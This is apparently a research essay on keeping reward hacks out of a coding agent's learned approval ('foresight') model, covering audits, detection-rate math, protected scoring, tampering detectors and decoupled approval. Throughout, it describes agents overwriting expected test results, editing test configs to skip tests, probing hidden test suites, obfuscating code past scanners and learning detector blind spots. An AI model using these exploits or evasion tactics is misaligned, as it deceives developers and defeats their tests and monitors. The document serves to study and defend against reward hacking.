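A developer can stop rewarding exploits without having a list of them. If a program passes the visible tests but fails tests the agent never saw, the developer can score the episode as a failure without knowing how the program passed. The new score is an *audited outcome*. It comes from a check the agent was not trained to pass, and it is meant to count exploits as failures. Every episode stays in the training data, but the foresight model learns from the new scores.

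For a coding agent, the developer lets each episode run to its end and saves the finished program, the agent's actions and a log of every file that changed. The developer then audits the episode by running held-out tests in a clean copy of the environment, to see whether the program works on new inputs, and by checking the log for changes to the test files. A person or a language model can also read the episode for anything else that looks wrong. An episode that passes every check gets a label of 1, and any other episode gets 0. The developer gives this label to every action in the episode or, with Monte Carlo labels, labels each step with the share of its continuations that pass the audit. The developer then fits the foresight model to these labels.

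The audit's findings serve only as labels, because the model has to score an early action before there is a finished program to test. *hacktrace* (2026), a method for detecting reward hacking in generated code, also keeps the evidence behind its labels out of the detector's inputs. It records attempted shortcuts separately from successful ones, since the two can differ. In one episode of *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that gives coding agents easy chances to cheat, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that Google's Gemini edited the test script but still submitted a correct program. A designer would label this episode 1 using held-out tests and 0 using the file log. A label of 1 wouldn't cause a leak, since the program works, but a designer who objects to the tampering itself should choose 0.

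### How many exploits the audit must catch

Suppose the audit catches a share $d$ of exploits and never rejects honest work. A caught exploit scores 0 and a missed one still scores 1, so the average label after the setup is

$$V_{\text{audited}}(\text{setup}) = h(1-d) + (1-h)\,p_0$$

To prevent a leak, this has to stay below $p_1$, the average without the setup. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d > 1 - \frac{p_1 - (1-h)\,p_0}{h}$$

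In the running example at $h = 0.6$, the audit has to catch only 17% of exploits. If the continuation policy exploits almost every time ($h = 0.95$), it has to catch 29%. On the hard task, where honest work succeeds 10% of the time without the setup and 5% with it, the audit has to catch 90%.

As $h$ approaches 1, the required share approaches $1 - p_1$, the failure rate of honest work. A missed exploit always gets a label of 1, so when honest work rarely gets that label, a few misses are enough to put the setup ahead. Audits therefore need to be most reliable on the hardest tasks, where developers presumably most want a foresight model.

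The developer can also do something other than score a caught exploit as 0. A label of −1 halves the required detection rate, since each caught exploit then cancels a missed one. Dropping caught exploits from the data has the opposite effect. The exploits that the audit missed stay in the data, and there are fewer failures to balance them. The setup's average becomes

$$\frac{h(1-d) + (1-h)\,p_0}{1 - hd}$$

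On the hard task with $d = 0.9$, this is 0.67, compared with 0.0975 if the developer keeps the caught exploits and labels them 0. At $h = 0.95$, the three treatments require these detection rates:

| Treatment of a caught exploit | Easy task ($p_0 = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.7$) | Hard task ($p_0 = 0.05$, $p_1 = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Label it −1 | 14% | 45% |
| Label it 0 | 29% | 90% |
| Drop the episode | 96% | 99.7% |

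Such choices can also matter a great deal in real evaluations. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Counting cheating attempts as failures, METR's standard practice, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Dropping them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left.

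METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. But all three calculations used the same model behaviour, so the more than twentyfold difference in results came from the scoring rule alone. The predictions of a foresight model fitted to the same episodes would also depend on that rule.

### What real audits catch and miss

Held-out tests are useful only while the agent can't access them. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. An agent that can do this may pass the held-out tests as easily as the visible ones.

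Held-out tests can also share the weaknesses of the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard programming problems and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a program that passed both the visible and held-out tests by using a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. Both sets of tests came from the same suite, which covered the possible inputs badly.

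The held-out tests also flagged some honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. These are false alarms in a count of reward hacks, but 0 is still a reasonable label for the audited outcome because the programs don't fully work. The check on test files produced clearer false alarms in six episodes where Gemini deleted the test script after solving the problem, apparently to tidy up.

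A language model judge did better than either check. On the problems with clear tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known hacks, and the held-out tests added little. But the dataset contained only 12 reward hacks among 308 submissions. Even a judge that caught all 12 could have a true detection rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. That would be enough for the easy task but not for the hard one. To establish a rate of at least 90%, a judge would have to catch all of 29 hacks. The true number of hacks is also uncertain, because people mainly reviewed submissions that an automated check had flagged.

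Judges may do worse on unfamiliar exploits, which are the main reason to audit outcomes instead of just deleting known exploits. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), small monitoring models couldn't separate reward hacking from honest failure, and changing their prompts only traded misses for false alarms. A more capable monitor could, but when it hadn't been told about an exploit, it usually described the agent's action correctly and did not judge it to be manipulation. These results come from one environment with small agents, but they suggest asking a judge to report what the agent did and using a separate rule to decide whether that counts as success.

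### Training selects the exploits that the audit misses

The detection rate $d$ depends on which exploits the agent uses, so it can fall even if the audit stays the same. Suppose the agent on the hard task has two exploits. It can overwrite the expected results, which the audit catches 99% of the time, or edit a configuration file so that the test runner skips difficult tests, which the audit catches 20% of the time. If 95% of the exploits in the data overwrite the results, the overall detection rate is 95%, above the required 90%.

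But the foresight model scores the two setups separately. At $h = 0.95$, preparing to overwrite the results scores about 0.01, preparing to skip tests scores 0.76, and honest work scores 0.10. An agent trained on these scores learns to prepare to skip tests. If 95% of exploits in the next batch involve skipping tests, the overall detection rate falls to 24%. By this point, the agent's training has optimized against the audit, even though the audit's verdict reached the agent only through the foresight model.

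Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and under ordinary RL the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't make the action look better to the overseer. That argument fails for a foresight model fitted to outcomes audited by the scanner, because the model learns that compression is valuable if episodes with compressed code pass the audit more often.

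*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides direct evidence of this kind of selection when a detector's verdicts go straight into the reward. The researchers trained a small language model on tasks with loopholes, using ten random seeds per experiment, and penalized answers flagged by either realistic detectors or simulated ones that made errors at random. In the coding task, simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed reward hacking at least as well as realistic detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The realistic detectors had consistent blind spots that the model could learn to exploit, while the random errors had no pattern to learn.

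For a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, Wong and colleagues calculate an average reward of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. This is equivalent to comparing the setup's audited value with $p_1$, and it predicts the outcome well when the detector's errors are random. With a realistic detector, the reward for hacking rises as the model learns what the detector misses.

They also found that a model that had learned to fool one language model judge fooled others that had taken no part in training, so a second judge is a weak substitute for a different kind of evidence, such as a file log. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but carried a greater risk of teaching the model to evade the detector, and a label of −1 for caught exploits probably carries a similar risk. When the detector reads the model's internal activations, they recommend dropping flagged answers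 instead of penalizing them. That advice applies to training a policy, where a dropped answer earns nothing, but dropping a caught exploit from a foresight model's training data raises the setup's average.

However, training doesn't find every gap. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models RL with a check that makes random errors. In this model, wrong answers die out when Youden's index $J$ is positive and take over when it is negative. $J$ is the share of right answers the check accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this with real, incomplete test suites, where $J$ was positive. Wrong solutions that passed the tests persisted during training but did not become more common.

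A positive $J$ is not enough when the errors follow a pattern. In the running example, with setups in a tenth of the episodes and $h = 0.6$, the observed score accepts every real fix and 17% of the other episodes. $J$ is therefore 0.83, yet an agent trained on the leaked scores learns to exploit every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which systematic errors led to the different outcomes in its title, and neither $J$ nor the overall error rate reliably predicted which would occur.

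### False alarms

An audit that rejects honest successes lowers the score that the setup has to beat. If it rejects a share $f$ of them, with or without the setup, the requirement becomes

$$d > 1 - (1-f)\,\frac{p_1 - (1-h)\,p_0}{h}$$

At $h = 0.95$ and $f = 0.3$, the audit has to catch 50% of exploits on the easy task, up from 29%, and 93% on the hard task, up from 90%. On hard tasks it can therefore make sense to accept many false alarms to catch a few more exploits. An audit with $d = 0.80$ and no false alarms would leak on the hard task, while one with $d = 0.95$ and $f = 0.3$ would not. Wong and colleagues also recommend sensitive detectors, even if these raise more false alarms.

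False alarms do more damage when they are concentrated on particular tasks. If a test rejects every correct solution, honest work on that task always scores 0, and a single missed exploit is enough for the setup to score higher on average. Nine problems in Gabor and colleagues' study had ambiguous or faulty tests, and many of these tests accepted only one of several valid answers. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded expected answers on four of the nine, compared with one of the other 145 problems. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the result makes sense if honest work has little chance of passing.

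Such tests are common even in prominent benchmarks. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI reported on the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of that coding benchmark. At least 59.4% of these problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit that it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to each project's code investigated these tasks several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated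 that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests, which cause false alarms, while others had low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents and researcher did so for only 4.1%. Both groups worked carefully on the same tasks, yet the engineers found more than twice as many of the gaps that an exploit could use. A single detection rate for an audit should therefore probably be reported with a wide margin of error.

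### Auditing only a sample

Five engineers can't review every training episode. If the developer audits a random tenth of them without error and the rest keep their observed scores, the effective detection rate is 10%, which is too low for either task at $h = 0.95$.

The developer can avoid this by training only on audited episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes with the setup at $h = 0.6$, about 100 would get an audited label. These labels would average close to 0.20, the true rate of real fixes, with a standard error of 0.04. This is easily enough to place the setup below the 0.70 for reading the code.

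Another option keeps all 1,000 episodes and counts each caught exploit as ten. Its label drops by 10, from 1 to −9, while the nine exploits outside the audited sample keep their labels of 1, so the ten labels correctly average 0. But they vary so much that the standard error for the setup is about 0.07, which is worse than with the audited episodes alone. The extra data helps mainly with honest actions, whose labels don't vary in this way.

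Auditing only the episodes that passed the original tests would take less work, since an episode that failed them can't contain a successful exploit. On the hard task, honest attempts succeed about one time in ten, so this would avoid most of the audits until exploits become common. However, any correct solutions that the original tests rejected would still be labelled 0.

The developer can also audit more heavily the tasks where reward errors are likely. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, close to half of the reward given in error went to real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify without running them. This pattern was not visible in the overall comparison of training runs. If the developer audits such tasks more heavily, the labels need weights to correct for it, or the model will learn from a distorted mix of episodes.

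### Corrections for noisy labels

Instead of re-scoring every episode, a developer could estimate how often the original check is wrong and adjust the labels mathematically. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, do this for RL on mathematical problems. Let $\rho_0$ be the share of wrong solutions that the check accepts and $\rho_1$ the share of right solutions that it rejects. If the observed score is $\tilde R$, the corrected score is

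$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

Its average equals the true success rate if the two error rates are known and are the same for every solution. An exploit makes the error rates differ between solutions, because the check accepts wrong programs far more often after a setup.

In the running example, with setups in 100 of 1,000 episodes and $h = 0.6$, 350 episodes end without a real fix, and 60 of these pass by using the exploit. $\rho_0$ is therefore about 0.17, and $\rho_1$ is 0. The correction lowers the setup's average from 0.80 to 0.76 and the average for reading the code from 0.70 to 0.64. The new average over all episodes is 0.65, which equals the rate of real fixes. But the setup still scores higher than reading the code, and its lead has grown from 0.10 to 0.12.

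No single pair of error rates can fix this, because the formula would subtract the same number from every label and divide by the same positive number, which can't change which action scores higher. Separate error rates for each action would work. After the setup, 75% of the episodes without a real fix pass the tests, so the formula gives (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.20, which is correct. But to estimate that 75% rate, the developer would have to know which action is the setup.

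Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real error rates can vary with a solution's content, so they also tested their method with a check that rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Training on uncorrected rewards lowered a small model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the correction above raised it to 31.2%. However, the check passed 20% of wrong answers in every format. An exploit would make that share uneven, which this experiment didn't test.

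They also point out that some RL algorithms take each answer's reward, subtract the average for its group of answers, and divide by the spread of the group's rewards. This cancels any correction that shifts and rescales all rewards equally, so they apply theirs after that step. A developer who normalized the foresight model's scores in the same way would also lose the effect of such a correction.

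Cai and colleagues estimate $\rho_1$ by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker and scaling up the number of mistakes it finds. To measure exploits, a developer would need to sample accepted episodes instead, and would learn more by comparing the results across different early actions than from one overall rate.

### Heath's pilot in Camera Dropbox

The experiment closest to training on audited outcomes is Heath's learned-approval pilot. In its best run, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Its average true return was −0.363, only slightly better than the −0.50 in move penalties that an agent gets by wandering for all 50 moves without scoring.

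The short training could explain the result by itself. The run lasted 1,536 steps, while the original experiment used about a million. Most of the pilot's configurations also had only one random seed. Heath notes that an agent has no opportunity to hack if it fails at everything, and that longer training might produce either better behaviour or renewed hacking.

Heath's labels already marked the hacks, so in effect he had an audit with $d = 1$. His approval subtracted the predicted probability of hacking. This is still a sensible design because it amounts to labelling a caught exploit −1, which halves the detection rate that an imperfect audit would need.

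Camera Dropbox would be a good environment for testing that prediction, because a researcher can identify every hack there exactly. They could label a chosen share of the hacks as intended behaviour, fit the classifiers to those labels and train for the full million steps. Repeating this with different shares would show how many hacks can be mislabelled before the agent starts blocking the camera again.

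## Keeping exploitable environments out of the training data

An audit re-scores exploited episodes after they happen. A developer can also choose the training data so that exploits earn no reward, or so that the foresight model never trains on the reward they earn. This usually requires less checking per episode, but the training data then covers less of the work the agent will do.

### Environments with protected scoring

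In the running example, the agent can cheat because it can change the file of expected test results. The developer could keep a clean copy of the tests on another machine and run the finished program against it there when the episode ends. The agent can still make its own copy of the file writable, but overwriting it no longer increases its reward. As calculated earlier for a repaired environment, the setup's average then falls to 0.20 or 0.50, depending on whether the continuation policy still tries the exploit. Both are below the 0.70 for reading the code, so the leak disappears without anyone inspecting an episode.

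Protected scoring mostly takes engineering work, but the developer also has to leave out tasks that it can't protect. If the score is a customer's rating, for example, running the scoring on a separate machine doesn't stop the agent from influencing the customer. Protected scoring doesn't fix weak tests either, since a program that passes ten copies of an easy test will pass them on any machine. It also doesn't fix flawed labels. In DeepMind's loan task, the agent couldn't change the labels, but they rewarded it for using nationality.

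A few unprotected environments can undo the benefit. Suppose a share $q$ of the training episodes with the setup come from environments where the exploit still works, and the model can't tell these from the protected ones. On the hard task (honest success rates of 10% without the setup and 5% with it) at $h = 0.95$, the setup scores higher than honest work when

$$0.9525\,q + 0.05\,(1-q) > 0.10, \quad\text{or}\quad q > 0.055$$

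This assumes that the continuation policy doesn't try the exploit in protected environments. On the easy task, the limit is about 42%. If the model can tell the environments apart, it learns to score the setup highly in the unprotected ones, whatever their share.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a value model from a protected environment in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, though this was not their main subject. Their agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world. Feedback reached an agent through a *register*, a pair of blocks whose distance apart encoded a number, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing a block. The researchers first trained one agent that received the true rewards directly, then used its Q-function as the approval for myopic agents that did depend on the register.

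The agent trained with ordinary RL through the register tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. A myopic agent trained on the protected agent's Q-function tampered in 18% and earned 13.4, close to the 14.8 earned by the agent with direct rewards. The myopic agent tampered when its route to the apples passed a register, but it didn't detour to reach one. This fits the leakage argument, because the Q-function did not reward approaching a register, while tampering with one still took a single action and brought an immediate gain. But the two versions of the task seem to have differed only in how feedback reached the agent, so the experiment provides little evidence about using such a model on unfamiliar work.

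### Episodes from policies that did not exploit

A developer who can't protect the scoring could use episodes from a smaller model, or from earlier in training, before the agent began to exploit. This lowers $h$ in the training data and may remove the setups too. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) suggests a natural time to collect such data, after developers train an AI to imitate human demonstrations and before they apply RL. People should still understand the AI's behaviour well enough then to rule out tampering.

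The episodes may already be on disk, but they show what helps the weaker policy that produced them. Suppose that when the current agent finishes the job, redesigning a module leads to a working program 90% of the time and a quick patch does so 60% of the time. When the weaker policy finishes it, the rates are 20% and 40%. A model fitted to the weaker policy's episodes will favour the patch, although the current agent would do much better with the redesign. Uesato and colleagues mention a mismatch in the other direction, because their approval estimated value under the best policy. Ideally, it would have estimated value under the agent's current policy as that policy changed.

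Showing that the old policy rarely exploited is also hard. A weak policy rarely succeeds honestly, so even a low exploit rate can cause a leak. If the policy succeeds honestly 2% of the time without the setup and 1% of the time with it, an exploit rate just above 1% after the setup is enough to cause one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 episodes with the setup and no exploits, and must be able to recognize an exploit if one occurs.

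Letting a different agent finish the episodes isn't enough to solve this. If the environment still rewards the exploit, the setup's average is still $h + (1-h)\,p_0$, where $h$ now describes the other agent. The loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker used a different model for the second step, and the hack still came back.

A setup can make an honest agent complete the exploit. For example, the agent could edit the test command so that running it also overwrites the expected results. Any careful agent that runs the tests before submitting its work would then trigger the exploit without knowing it, so $h$ would be close to 1.

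### A small trusted set and a large untrusted one

A developer can keep the questionable episodes and use a small set of trusted ones to interpret them. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built a benchmark for this. Each example comes with several automatic measurements of whether something good happened. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted set, but the untrusted set contains some unlabeled *fake positives*, examples where every measurement is positive even though the good outcome didn't happen. The task is to distinguish these from the real positives.

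In one dataset, short Python programs try to steal or protect a diamond in a vault, and three print statements report whether it is still there. In a fake positive, the program might remove the diamond and replace the function that describes the vault's contents, so the statements still report the diamond as present. The results use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.5.

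| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 in each of 8 variants | 20% | 8% | The two best methods reached 0.93 and 0.91 |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | The best method beat the baselines but not a classifier trained on the true answers |
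| Correctness of Python functions | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | No method clearly beat the baselines |

Most of the methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements, then fit a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The best probe on the diamonds used cases where the measurements disagreed, such as the conflicting footage left when an AI tampers with one camera but not another. Roger and colleagues trained the probe to distinguish examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples, hoping it would also recognize tampering that falsified every measurement.

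They could set a useful cut-off for this probe without knowing the true answers. They aimed to let 5% of the fake positives through and let through 3.8%. For a foresight model, an audit with the same error rate would catch 96% of exploits, but it would probably also raise many false alarms. If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.93 implies that this cut-off rejects nearly 40% of the real positives. By the formula in the previous section, an audit with that many false alarms would have to catch 94% of exploits on the hard task at $h = 0.95$, so this one would pass by a small margin.

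A coding agent's work is closer to the tasks in the function dataset, where this approach failed. The trusted set contained only functions of four lines or fewer, and the untrusted set contained longer ones. Conflicting test results are weak evidence of tampering here, because a program with an ordinary bug also passes some tests and fails others. Roger and colleagues consider this dataset the closest to a problem that developers will soon face, although they made it less realistic by showing the model the test cases.

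They also used fixed examples, so no agent was trying to evade the detectors. Uesato and colleagues did test a tampering detector against an agent in training. The detector caught all the tampering in episodes from another agent. When they added its output as a penalty to ordinary RL, the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and got past the detector in 46%. A foresight model that uses detector-based labels has the same weakness, though the pressure on the detector is less direct.

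More recent detectors also rely on trusted examples. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to a model's weights and record how its loss on each example changes. If the loss on a new example doesn't move with the losses on trusted examples, the model probably processed it unusually. The method mostly targets *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several types of backdoor in language models. However, it assumes that the model handles every trusted example normally, and a planted trigger is probably easier to detect than an exploit the model found during RL.

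### Decoupled approval

An agent can also corrupt the feedback itself, whatever the quality of the model or person behind it. *Decoupled approval*, the main proposal of Uesato and colleagues, prevents an action from improving its own feedback. In each state $s$, the algorithm samples two actions independently from the agent's policy $\pi_\theta$. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$, called the query. It then updates the policy's parameters $\theta$ using only the query:

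$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde d\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\tilde d$ is the approval the agent receives, after any tampering. If the approval is positive, the update makes $k$ more likely.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the approval of every query. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval and $c_{s'}$ the amount that tampering adds in the next state $s'$. The average update is then proportional to

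$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The second term splits into a product because $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$, and the algorithm chose $k$ independently of $a$. The last factor is always zero because probabilities sum to 1, so raising some must lower others. Therefore, tampering does not affect the update on average.

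Suppose the true approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to whatever approval comes next, and the agent presses the button half the time. If the agent asks about the action it takes, pressing gets 10 and working gets 1. With decoupling, the button adds 5 on average to the approval for each action, so pressing gets 5 and working gets 6, which is the same difference as in the true approval.

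The assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandizing action, which raises only its own approval. If the button adds 10 only to queries about pressing it, pressing earns 5 and working earns 1. Decoupling still gives some protection, because the agent gains from pressing only if it already presses more than 10% of the time.

In the apple task, decoupling reduced tampering by the policy-gradient agent from 18% to 6% of episodes and raised its return from 13.4 to 13.7. Tampering by an agent that used Q-learning, another RL method, fell from 26% to 12%. The agent with direct rewards also disturbed the registers in 6% of episodes, so the remaining tampering may be mostly accidental. Each result is an average of two training runs.

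Decoupling doesn't remove a leak already in the approval. A foresight model that has learned a score of 0.80 for making the file writable will return 0.80 for that query, whether or not the agent carries it out. Decoupling also means the developer can't label the query with the outcome of the real episode, because that episode usually followed a different action. If the developer instead gets the label by running the query in a copy of the same environment, the exploit works again. If people supply the label, they have to judge actions whose effects they never see, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder.

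### Hiding the inputs that reveal an exploit

The developer can also leave the exploitable episodes in the data and remove the inputs that identify the exploitable setup, such as file permissions. As calculated earlier, a model that can't tell writable files from read-only ones gives both an average score of 0.71, so the agent gains nothing from the setup. This requires almost no extra data, and the developer only has to know which inputs to hide.

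Hiding everything that reveals a setup is hard. Suppose the developer hides the file permissions, but a line in the log still appears after 80% of setups and 5% of other actions. If setups occur in a tenth of the episodes and $h = 0.6$, the model gives about 0.76 to states with the line and 0.70 to states without it. The setup then scores about 0.05 more on average than reading the code, so hiding the permissions has roughly halved the leak from 0.10. But the agent can partly restore it by choosing setups that produce the log line. Tone revealed nationality in the loan task in much the same way.

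A foresight model that scores actions must also read them, and the command that changes a file's permissions is itself the setup. The developer could hide the permissions and score only the resulting state, but this would also remove any legitimate information they carry; for example, a wrong permission may be the bug the agent has to fix.

### Whether clean data can cover the agent's work

The main objection is that a foresight model trained on clean data will be unreliable where the agent works. Farquhar and colleagues make the related point that keeping agents in well-understood environments, such as games, is a good idea in many cases, but that developers don't intend advanced agents for such environments. Training the agent also makes the foresight model's errors worse, since the agent learns to take whichever actions the model overrates.

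More clean data of the same sort doesn't fully solve the problem. In a protected environment with thorough tests, a program passes if and only if it works, so the model can't learn from the data whether it should predict passing or working. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which tests a later method on the measurement tampering benchmark, describes such cases as fundamentally underspecified. A model that has learned to predict passing tests may work out that an unfamiliar exploit would pass them too.

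In the story dataset's untrusted stories, the AI often makes its profit by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering even when the profit is real. Probes fitted on the trusted set scored well below 0.5 on these stories, so they ranked fake profits above real ones more often than not. Good results on harder examples can also be misleading. EleutherAI, a research group, trained anomaly detectors only on easy examples and tested them on hard ones. It then pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by checking whether the name "Alice" or "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The group has since made the names more varied.

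Still, a clean model should be compared with a leaking one, which can be accurate and still rank the setup above honest work every time. Suppose a clean model's scores for the setup and for honest work have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. On the easy task, the true scores are 0.50 and 0.70, and the model almost never ranks them wrongly. On the hard task, they are 0.05 and 0.10, and it ranks them wrongly about 24% of the time. That is a serious loss of accuracy, but at $h = 0.95$ a model with a full leak scores the setup at 0.95, above honest work on both tasks. When the scoring is sound, a clean model's mistakes also lead to disappointing results, so the developer can find and correct them.

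A more constructive reply is to find inputs for which the clean data don't determine the right prediction. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) trains several models to do well on the original data but disagree on new inputs, then uses a few labels from the new setting to choose between them. For a coding agent, one model might predict whether a program works and another whether it passes the tests. They would disagree mainly about exploits, so the developer could audit a few of those episodes and keep the model that was right. Training the models to disagree should work better than training them separately, as Choudhury does with PRMs, but it helps only if one of them has learned to predict the right outcome.

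No technique for this is reliable everywhere. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods for avoiding misleading cues on one benchmark often did badly on another, and it recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem being solved. For a developer of coding agents, the most similar of the four tampering datasets is function correctness, where no technique beat the baselines.

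### Comparing the regimes

| Training regime | Protection | Data cost | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected scoring | Strong against tampering, none against weak tests | Engineering work for each environment; some tasks drop out | Small on similar tasks, possibly large elsewhere |
| Weaker or earlier policies | Good if they almost never complete the exploit, even by accident | Little for the episodes, more to check them | Large where the current agent is much more capable |
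| Trusted and untrusted data | Ranges from good to none, depending on the task | A small trusted set and several measurements per episode | Many honest successes may be rejected |
| Decoupled approval | Strong against most corruption of feedback, none against a leak already in the approval | A separate judgment for an action not taken | None in the apple task; people may judge less accurately |
| Hidden inputs | Weak if other inputs reveal the setup | Almost none | Depends on what honest information the inputs carried |

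Protected scoring is the best starting point for coding agents, because it removes the reward for tampering without anyone having to judge each episode. It also combines well with decoupled approval. Uesato and colleagues used both, and their policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than an agent with no incentive to tamper. For tasks whose scoring can't be protected, data from a weaker policy are safer than a detector that no one has tested against an agent in training, though a foresight model trained on those data will undervalue some of the current agent's best plans.

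## Training on overseers' predictions without showing them outcomes

Audits, protected scoring and weaker policies all try to make realized outcomes safe to learn from, but a developer can also train without them. Overseers predict how much each action will help, and the developer fits the foresight model to those predictions. If no overseer foresees an exploit, its payoff can't enter the labels, however often the agent uses it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend this kind of approval. Their rule stops overseers from observing an action's results, but scores can still influence overseers indirectly.

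### The labelling procedure

For a coding agent, the developer splits the record of each episode into the task and the agent's actions, which overseers can be shown, and the test results and final score, which they can't. The developer picks a step and shows an overseer the task, everything the agent did before that step, and the action it took. The overseer then gives a probability in answer to a question such as "If the agent carries on from here, how likely is it to really fix the bug?" The system locks the answer before the overseer can learn anything more about the episode.

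Let $q_i$ be the overseer's prediction for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and let $f_\theta$ be the foresight model with parameters $\theta$. The developer fits the model by minimizing

$$\sum_i \big(f_\theta(s_i,a_i) - q_i\big)^2$$

As with outcome labels, the score for each kind of action approaches the average label for that kind. In the running example, overseers who judge honest work well but don't know about the exploit would predict 0.50 after the agent makes the test file writable and 0.70 after it reads the code. The exploit rate $h$ doesn't affect these labels, so making the file writable scores lower than reading the code even if the agent cheats every time.

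The developer also has to keep outcomes out of the fitting, including model selection. Suppose they train ten versions of the model and keep the one whose scores best match the rewards that episodes received. This choice favours any version that happens to overrate steps that set up reward hacks, even though the training labels contained no outcome information. It is safer to choose the version that best matches overseers' predictions on held-out steps.

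The wording of the question also matters. At $h = 0.6$, an overseer who knows about the exploit would answer 0.80 if asked whether the tests will pass and 0.20 if asked whether the agent will fix the bug. If the developer asks about the tests and a share $k$ of overseers know about the exploit, the setup's average label is $0.5 + 0.3k$, which exceeds 0.70 when more than two thirds of them know. On the hard task at $h = 0.95$, it is enough for about 6% of them to know.

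### Seeing the immediate result

Rohin Shah, senior author of the MONA paper, has suggested that when an agent uses a computer, the overseer could also see the immediate result of each action. He thinks this is safe and would prevent silly mistakes. For example, an agent booking a restaurant table might click on "Menu", and an inattentive overseer might approve. An overseer who sees the menu open would know the click didn't help.

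Showing the overseer an action's immediate result is safer than showing the end of the episode because the immediate result follows from a single action. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, so the exploit hasn't happened yet when the overseer labels the setup. For example, after the agent makes the test file writable, the overseer sees the new permissions but no passing tests. The end of the episode also reflects every later action, including the exploit, so an overseer who sees it can credit the setup with the exploit's reward. MONA's incentive theorem already allows for showing immediate results, because a MONA agent keeps an incentive to control the state its action leads to.

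This protection depends on the size of a step. Shah would let each step of a computer-using agent contain perhaps 100 small operations, such as clicks. An agent could then make the file writable, overwrite it and run the tests in one step, and the immediate result would show every test passing. That would be a single-step hack, which MONA isn't meant to prevent. The last step of an episode also needs care, because its immediate result may include the final score.

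### How outcomes reach overseers

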